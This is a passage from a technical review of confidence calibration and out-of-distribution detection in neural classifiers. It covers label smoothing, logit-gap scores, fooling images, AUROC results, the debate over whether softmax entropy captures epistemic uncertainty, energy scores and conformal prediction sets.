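Label smoothing could account for nearly all of this underconfidence. Sharma used a smoothing strength of 0.1, which would lower the average confidence of an otherwise calibrated four-class network from 96.2% to about 89%. That drop of about 7 points is very close to the measured errors. The match could be partly luck, because memorizing labels raises confidence at the same time, and Sharma didn't train a network without smoothing for comparison. But smoothing of this strength would also be enough to explain most of ConvNeXt's error. For a thousand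 classes, the same calculation predicts that a network with ConvNeXt's accuracy would be underconfident by 8.6 points, and Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4.

*Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfidence as typical of other medical networks, those that outline tumors or organs by classifying every pixel, when they are trained with a loss that measures how well the outlined regions overlap with the correct ones. Such losses have a different minimum from cross-entropy, so this is little evidence about ordinary classifiers.

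### Top-two probabilities on retinal scans

*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* plots the probabilities of the top two classes, whereas calibration surveys mostly omit the runner-up. Its small network, with 1.2 million weights, classifies scans as normal or as one of three eye diseases, with 95% accuracy on 10,933 test scans. Many scans get 40% to 70% for the top class and 20% to 45% for the runner-up, so narrow gaps are common. But some mistakes have a wide gap, including one where the network gives 93.8% to the wrong disease. In other mistakes, the top class gets 50% to 80% and the correct class gets less than 30%.

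The researchers didn't test calibration, but their training method gives a reason to doubt some of these gaps. Normal scans were 5.8 times as common in the training set as scans showing drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. To stop the network from neglecting drusen, the researchers weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. A network that minimizes this weighted loss predicts as if the classes were equally common, so its "drusen" logit is too high relative to its "normal" logit by log 5.8, or about 1.8. If it gives 60% to "drusen" and 40% to "normal", the correct probabilities at the original frequencies are closer to 21% and 79%.

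The mistakes fit this explanation. The network classified 96 normal scans as drusen but only 13 drusen scans as normal. A quarter of its 1,137 drusen predictions were wrong. Part of the difference between 96 and 13 would occur anyway, since there were nearly six times as many normal scans as drusen scans. Applying the correction that Richard and Lippmann proposed for changed class frequencies would show how much of the rest comes from the weights.

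The figures come from a single training run. Scans from the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, and as in Sharma's first attempt, this overlap may make the network look better than it would on new patients.

### Language models choosing among answers

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question works much like an image classifier, because its softmax gives a probability to each answer letter. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI compared these probabilities with accuracy on a set of exam questions. The calibration error was 0.7% after the model had learned to predict text and 7.4% after further training, which included training on human preferences. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in other models. They attribute it to "preference collapse", in which a model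 trained on human preferences comes to favor the preferred response far more strongly than people do. This carries over to answer letters and makes the model overconfident. In their experiments, further training on questions from the relevant subject reduced the overconfidence. Before preference training, a model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so its good calibration at that stage fits what Berta and colleagues say about single-pass training.

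### Confidence as a warning of mistakes

Low confidence can be a useful warning of mistakes even if the confidence percentages are wrong. For Sharma's brain scans, the warning signal was the spread of the softmax values, averaged over 20 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Withholding the 5% of scans with the most even spread raised the transformer's accuracy from 96.2% on all scans to 98.0% on the rest. The withheld scans, about 56 of 1,112, contained roughly half of its 43 mistakes.

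Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, measured this ability in 84 ImageNet classifiers. They also checked whether some other calculation from the same logits, including the gap between the top two, would be a better warning. Here are their results for two networks. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gets 50%:

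| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Confidence, temperature fitted for calibration | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| Confidence, temperature fitted for this task | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Top softmax value minus runner-up's | 79.9% | 86.0% |
| Logit gap | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Highest logit | 63.5% | 78.8% |
| Highest logit, normalized | 87.4% | 85.5% |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is far more accurate than VGG16, but its confidence is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its error rate never fell below 5%, no matter how many of its least confident predictions were excluded. The logit gap is a much better signal than confidence for this network, but a slightly worse one for VGG16 and VGG19.

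The two signals differ because confidence depends on every class, while the logit gap depends only on the top two. Suppose a network gives one photograph 60% for the top class and 1% for the runner-up, with the remaining 39% split equally among the other 998 classes. It gives a second photograph 70% for the top class, 29% for the runner-up and almost nothing for the others. The second photograph has higher confidence, but the first has a larger logit gap, 4.1 against 0.9. If the 39% is a by-product of training, for example with smoothed labels, the prediction for the first photograph is more likely to be correct.

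Low temperatures have a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, confidence rises to 99.9% for the first photograph but only to 85% for the second, so their ranking by confidence reverses.

Real networks do spread probability like this. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and below together get about twice the runner-up's share. Cattelan and Silva therefore look for scores that ignore the long tail. Their best one subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit and divides the highest result by a measure of their overall size:

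$$\frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

A larger $p$ reduces the influence of small logits. The best value of $p$ was usually between 4 and 6, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to find it. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could classify 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

Some adjustment of this kind clearly helped 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, including VGG16 and VGG19, plain confidence worked as well as anything Cattelan and Silva tried. The sample includes all the ImageNet classifiers that come with the PyTorch software library, plus several that an earlier survey had singled out, some for unusually poor results. So the share of networks in actual use that would benefit could be quite different.

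Cattelan and Silva found that networks whose confidence often exceeded 99.9% tended to separate right from wrong answers well, while networks that separated them poorly tended to be underconfident. They had expected overconfidence to cause the poor separation, but suspect label smoothing and mixup instead. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that label smoothing erases the differences between easy and hard images. Once each network used its best confidence score, its accuracy almost completely determined how well it could avoid mistakes by declining to answer.

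Confidence scores that are better at flagging wrong answers don't necessarily give more accurate probabilities. Cattelan and Silva report a calibration error of 13.1% without correction, 3.0% with a temperature fitted for calibration, and 10.4% with one fitted to separate right from wrong answers. A hospital could use one score to decide which scans go to a doctor and another to report probabilities.

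The gains persisted under distribution shift, using settings chosen on clean images. At the second level of corruption, a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 58.9%. It could return to 80.8% by rejecting some images, which left 52% classified when it used confidence to choose them and 59% when it used the normalized logit. On ImageNet-V2, the corresponding figures were 76% and 79%.

These results are some of the best evidence that the logit gap helps predict whether a network's answer is right. But they depend only on how the network's predictions are ranked, not on the size of the gaps. Doubling every logit would turn odds of 55 to 1 into about 3,000 to 1 but leave the logit gap's score for EfficientNet-V2-XL at 86.0%.

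## Tests on unfamiliar images

When a network that classifies handwritten digits receives a picture of a shirt, the softmax still gives at least one of its ten classes 10% or more, although none of them is right. The network's accuracy on such pictures is zero, so it is always overconfident by at least 10 percentage points. The gap between the top two classes has no correct value either. At best, confidence will be clearly lower than it is for digits, so that a user can spot the shirt. Corrupted photographs and new collections of ImageNet pictures are a milder case because most of those images still have a right answer.

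### Unrecognizable images with near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to get high softmax values. They started with random images, then altered them at random and kept the highest-scoring image for each class, repeating this over thousands of generations. One version of the method changed pixels individually and produced images that looked like television static. The other colored each pixel by a formula based on its position and produced regular patterns.

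With LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, both the static and the patterned images soon reached 99.99% confidence despite looking nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the static images had a median confidence of only 21.59% across the classes, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

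Many of the patterns contained a distinctive detail of the class, such as red stitching for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a detail is enough for a classifier to assign the class. Training divides the space of possible images among the classes, and a class's region can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of the training images.

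Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate. ImageNet has many breeds, and a pattern that raises the logit of one spaniel probably raises the logits of other spaniels too, so no single breed gets most of the probability. Another possible reason is that the network saw more pictures of dogs and cats in training.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra class for the fooling images. On ImageNet, this lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. It didn't work on the digits, where new images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. All of these images came from a search for high confidence, so they don't show how often ordinary unfamiliar images get high confidence.

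### Ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used unfamiliar images that nobody had optimized. Their main measure was the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images get 99%, 95% and 80%, and two unfamiliar ones get 90% and 60%. The familiar image wins in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. (Cattelan and Silva used the same measure to compare right and wrong answers.)

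| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |

An average confidence of 91% on pure noise is far too high as a probability. But confidence is usually even higher on real digits, so it still separates the two fairly well. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence. If every familiar image got 99.9% and every unfamiliar one got 99%, the AUROC would be 100%, even though the confidence on the unfamiliar images would be 99 points too high.

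Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to spot. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a network that labels the parts of speech in newspaper text. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text was 80% with tweets but only 61% with blog posts, which read more like newspapers.

A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms if unfamiliar images are rare. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones. If ten images in a thousand were unfamiliar, that threshold would reject six or seven of them, along with about 50 familiar images. The paper's method, ODIN, raises the temperature and slightly alters each image before scoring it, which cut the 34.7% to 4.3%. ODIN would reject nine or ten of the ten unfamiliar images, but it would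 still reject about 50 familiar ones.

### The dispute over softmax confidence

Many researchers have argued that softmax confidence can reflect only ambiguity between known classes and not a network's ignorance. Pearce and colleagues collected statements to this effect, including one from Pearce's own doctoral thesis. Another comes from an early version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, in which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) called softmax entropy "inherently inappropriate to capture epistemic uncertainty". (Entropy measures how evenly the softmax values are spread, so high entropy means low confidence.)

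Softmax confidence picks out unfamiliar images better than chance, which it would not do if its critics were entirely right. Pearce and colleagues found that its published AUROCs ranged from about 75% to 99%, where chance is 50%, and that methods designed to measure epistemic uncertainty usually added only one to five points. They offer two explanations for why an ordinary network does this well.

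The first concerns the directions of the last layer's weights. A picture's features can be drawn as an arrow $h$, and the weights of class $k$ as another arrow $w_k$ in the same space. Apart from a constant, which tends to be small in trained networks, the logit is

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two arrows. A picture gets high confidence if its arrow is long and points along one class's weights, and low confidence if it points between classes. Cross-entropy with a weight penalty is lowest when the class arrows are equally long and evenly spread, because this keeps the classes as far apart as possible. Two classes then point in opposite directions, and three are 120 degrees apart. Even spacing also leaves the most room between classes, where an unfamiliar picture gets low confidence. Pearce and colleagues found roughly this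 arrangement in trained networks, although related classes, such as dog breeds, point in somewhat similar directions.

One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters. Small networks were trained on three kinds of digit, with those weights either fixed in various patterns or left free to train. Pictures of clothing served as the unfamiliar images. Accuracy was about 99.5% with every pattern, but AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or left free to train.

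When a classifier's weight vectors are unevenly spread, its confidence can rise as an image turns away from the top class. Suppose the image and three classes are all represented by vectors of length 1, with two classes pointing in opposite directions and the third at right angles to both. An image that points exactly along one of the opposite pair gets 66.5% confidence. If it turns about 26 degrees away from both that class and the third, confidence rises to 70%, because the third class's score falls more than the top class's. With three evenly spread classes, the same turn lowers confidence from 69% to 64%.

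The second explanation is that a network learns during training to respond mainly to the details that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar picture contains few of those details, or has them in odd combinations, so its features tend to be weaker or to form an unusual pattern. Weaker features make the feature vector $h$ shorter. Halving the length of $h$ halves every logit and every gap between logits, as a temperature of 2 would. The length of $h$ therefore acts as an inverse temperature that varies from picture to picture.

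Pearce and colleagues tested the filter idea by giving a digit classifier more than 100 million random 9×9-pixel black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognizable traces of digits. In another test, deeper networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images even after their accuracy had stopped improving.

The two explanations combine in a simplified formula for the top class's softmax value:

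$$q_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle to the nearest class, and the formula assumes evenly spread weights of length 1 and equal logits for all the other classes. With ten classes, it gives these values:

| Picture | Feature length | Cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Weak features | 5 | 1 | 96.6% |
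| Unusual combination | 10 | 0.5 | 98.0% |
| Both | 5 | 0.5 | 70.2% |

All three unfamiliar pictures rank below the familiar one, so the AUROC would be 100%. But the classifier still assigns two of them more than 96% for a class that can't be right. Pearce and colleagues' explanations can therefore be correct even if the softmax values are inaccurate, and they state that their results are not evidence about calibration.

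### Why some unfamiliar images get high confidence

Pearce and colleagues argue that low-dimensional diagrams of classifiers are misleading for images, whose pixel values are bounded. These diagrams often show confidence rising with distance from the training data, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs scaled up without limit. Pearce and colleagues compared two reasons why detection of unfamiliar images fails. In *extrapolation*, an unfamiliar image's features lie beyond the training features, where confidence is even higher. In *overlap*, its features lie among those of familiar images, so no score computed from the features can tell the two apart.

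To separate the two, they fitted a set of bell-shaped clouds to the training features and scored each image by how densely training features filled its surroundings. This density score can catch an image that lies beyond the training features, but not one that lies among them. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, using the other four each time as unfamiliar images:

| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Gain from density | Remaining shortfall |
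|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Pearce and colleagues attribute the 4.2 points to extrapolation and ambiguity in the training data, and the other 7.4 to overlap. These figures are averages. Overlap was the larger cause on the three color datasets and the smaller one on the two simple grayscale datasets. The 7.4 figure may be too high because it includes any mismatch between the fitted clouds and the real distribution of features.

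Other evidence suggests that much of the overlap is real. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, using examples of both, which an ordinary detector doesn't have. Even so, the classifier couldn't fully separate them on the harder datasets for any of four ImageNet networks, though a more flexible classifier might have done better. In a smaller test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require it to learn how dogs differ from cats. When they then showed it dogs, a score based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

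Li and colleagues object more broadly that a classifier learns which of its known classes fits an image best, rather than whether any of them fits. They don't think a better score can fix this, though they acknowledge that plain softmax confidence remains competitive with more elaborate detectors.

Starting from a network trained on a large, varied dataset seems to help a classifier detect unfamiliar images. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on satellite photographs, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves. The average AUROC was 99.5% with entropy and close to 100% with feature density. But these datasets look very different, which may make the task easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors get worse when all the training images come from a single field, such as medical imaging,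 so results on varied benchmarks may be too optimistic for hospitals.

### Ambiguous training images

Mukhoti and colleagues' main counterargument is that the usual benchmarks contain few ambiguous images. If a network correctly gives 50% to each of two classes on a smudged digit, low confidence no longer distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that mixes ordinary digits with computer-generated ones that fit several labels. With pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 84%, compared with 97.7% for an ensemble and 99.8% for their own feature-density method. Pearce and colleagues got about 94% with entropy after training on ordinary digits.

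The ambiguity also matters when researchers use uncertainty to choose which images to label next. In one test, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and chose more from a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every ordinary one. The network never exceeded 50% accuracy when they chose by softmax entropy, but it reached 70% with 240 labelled images when they chose by feature density. With entropy, they kept choosing ambiguous digits, whose labels did little to improve the network.

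They also prove that a single network can be more confident about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar but ambiguous one. Suppose two networks both assign 50% to each of two classes for an ambiguous digit. For an unfamiliar image, one network assigns 99% and 1%, and the other assigns 1% and 99%. Their average output is the same for both images, so only their disagreement shows that the second is unfamiliar. Either network alone would be 50% confident about the digit and 99% confident about the unfamiliar image. In general, if an ensemble disagrees more about one image than another, but its average outputs for the two are about equally spread out, at least one member must be more certain about the image with more disagreement.

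Pearce and colleagues accept the proof but point out that it concerns individual members. They still expect softmax entropy to be higher on unfamiliar images when averaged over many networks and images. They also suggest checking a network's accuracy on its training and test images, since a network with high accuracy on both can't be facing much ambiguity. This seems right for CIFAR-10 but is less reassuring for ImageNet, where many images have several valid labels.

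On the usual benchmarks, Mukhoti and colleagues' results agree fairly well with Pearce and colleagues'. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax entropy had AUROCs of 94% against house numbers and 89% against CIFAR-100, while feature density had 98% and 91%. On ImageNet-O, softmax entropy was no better than guessing, scoring between 50% and 51% for all three networks tested, including VGG-16. Feature density scored between 52% and 63%. ImageNet-O is an extreme test, because its creators selected pictures from outside ImageNet's thousand classes that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

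### Overall logit size and prediction sets

Since the softmax uses only the differences between logits, it discards their overall level. An *energy score* keeps it:

$$S = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The energy is $-S$, where $S$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The logarithm of the confidence equals the top logit minus $S$. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that this makes confidence a special case of an energy score, computed after subtracting the top logit from every logit.

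*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-100 images that a ResNet-56 classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The model was right about the first but ranked the true class of the second 27th. Their energy scores $S$ were 32.49 and 14.08, respectively. At such high confidence, $S$ almost equals the top logit, so the second image had a much lower top logit, but one still far enough above the others to give nearly the same confidence.

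$S$ is not guaranteed to be low on unfamiliar images, because training doesn't determine the logits' common level, as Lerma and Lucas showed with their altered VGG19. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that $S$ measures how common an input is under a probability distribution implied by the network, but they define that distribution from $S$ itself, and it doesn't have to match the distribution of training images. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the energy score was within about half a point of softmax entropy on every unfamiliar dataset.

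Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the energy score to improve *prediction sets*, lists of classes that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In APS, a common method, each class's score is roughly the sum of the softmax values from the top class down to that class. APS computes the correct class's score for each labelled held-out image and sets a threshold that 90% of these scores stay within. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is within the threshold. If the softmax values are 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the scores are 70%, 90%, 96% and 100%, and a threshold of 95% gives a set of two classes.

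The 90% figure is an average over images from the same source as the held-out ones. It doesn't apply to unfamiliar images, whose correct class isn't on the list. For these, the best result is a very long or empty set, which serves as a warning.

The 2026 method multiplies each class's score by a factor close to $S$ before comparing it with the threshold. For the two CIFAR-100 images, the factors are about 32 and 14, so the limit is 2.3 times looser for the second image. The researchers tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with scenes from a dataset called Places365 as the unfamiliar images. These are the average set sizes at the 90% level, out of 100 classes:

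| Method | CIFAR-100, softmax only | CIFAR-100, with energy | Places365, softmax only | Places365, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 3.16 | 6.18 | 86.76 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.70 | 5.53 |
| SAPS | 2.87 | 2.87 | 3.78 | 5.55 |

APS sets grow so much because an APS score can't exceed 100%, so once the loosened limit passes that level, all 100 classes enter the set. RAPS and SAPS add a penalty for each step down the ranking, which keeps their sets short. An average of 5.5 classes instead of 3.1 would be a weak warning for any one image. Some Places365 scenes, such as castles and forests, are also CIFAR-100 classes, so not all of these images were unfamiliar. The energy score did help on ordinary images when the required rate was very high. At a required rate of 99%, it shrank the average APS set for ImageNet from 39 classes to 33.

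### From a warning to a probability

A score that ranks images well can still be hard to turn into an accurate probability, because the right probability depends on what fraction of the images are unfamiliar. Suppose a digit network is 98% accurate on digits with an average confidence of 98%, and gives noise an average confidence of 91%. Overall, it is overconfident by about 0.9 points if 1% of its inputs are noise, and by about 9 points if 10% are. The AUROC is the same in both cases, but a correction fitted to one mixture would be wrong for the other.

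In *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) tried to correct the probabilities directly. They use "out-of-distribution" broadly, to include rotated and shifted images that a network may still classify correctly. Rejecting all such images would discard many correct predictions, so they wanted an accurate confidence for each image. After temperature scaling, a VGG16 on altered CIFAR-10 images still gave high confidence to many of its mistakes.

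Their method trains a small second network on the first one's logits, with an extra class for "the first network is wrong". It then combines the new probability of the predicted class, $\mu$, with the probability of a mistake, $m$:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \sqrt{(1-\mu)\,m}$$

If $\mu$ is 30% and $m$ is 60%, the confidence is 35%. Shao and colleagues report consistently lower calibration error than with temperature scaling and two other corrections. But the second network must train on labelled images from the new setting. A simplified version can be adapted to another setting by refitting only $K+2$ numbers (12 for CIFAR-10), but it still needs some labelled images from that setting.
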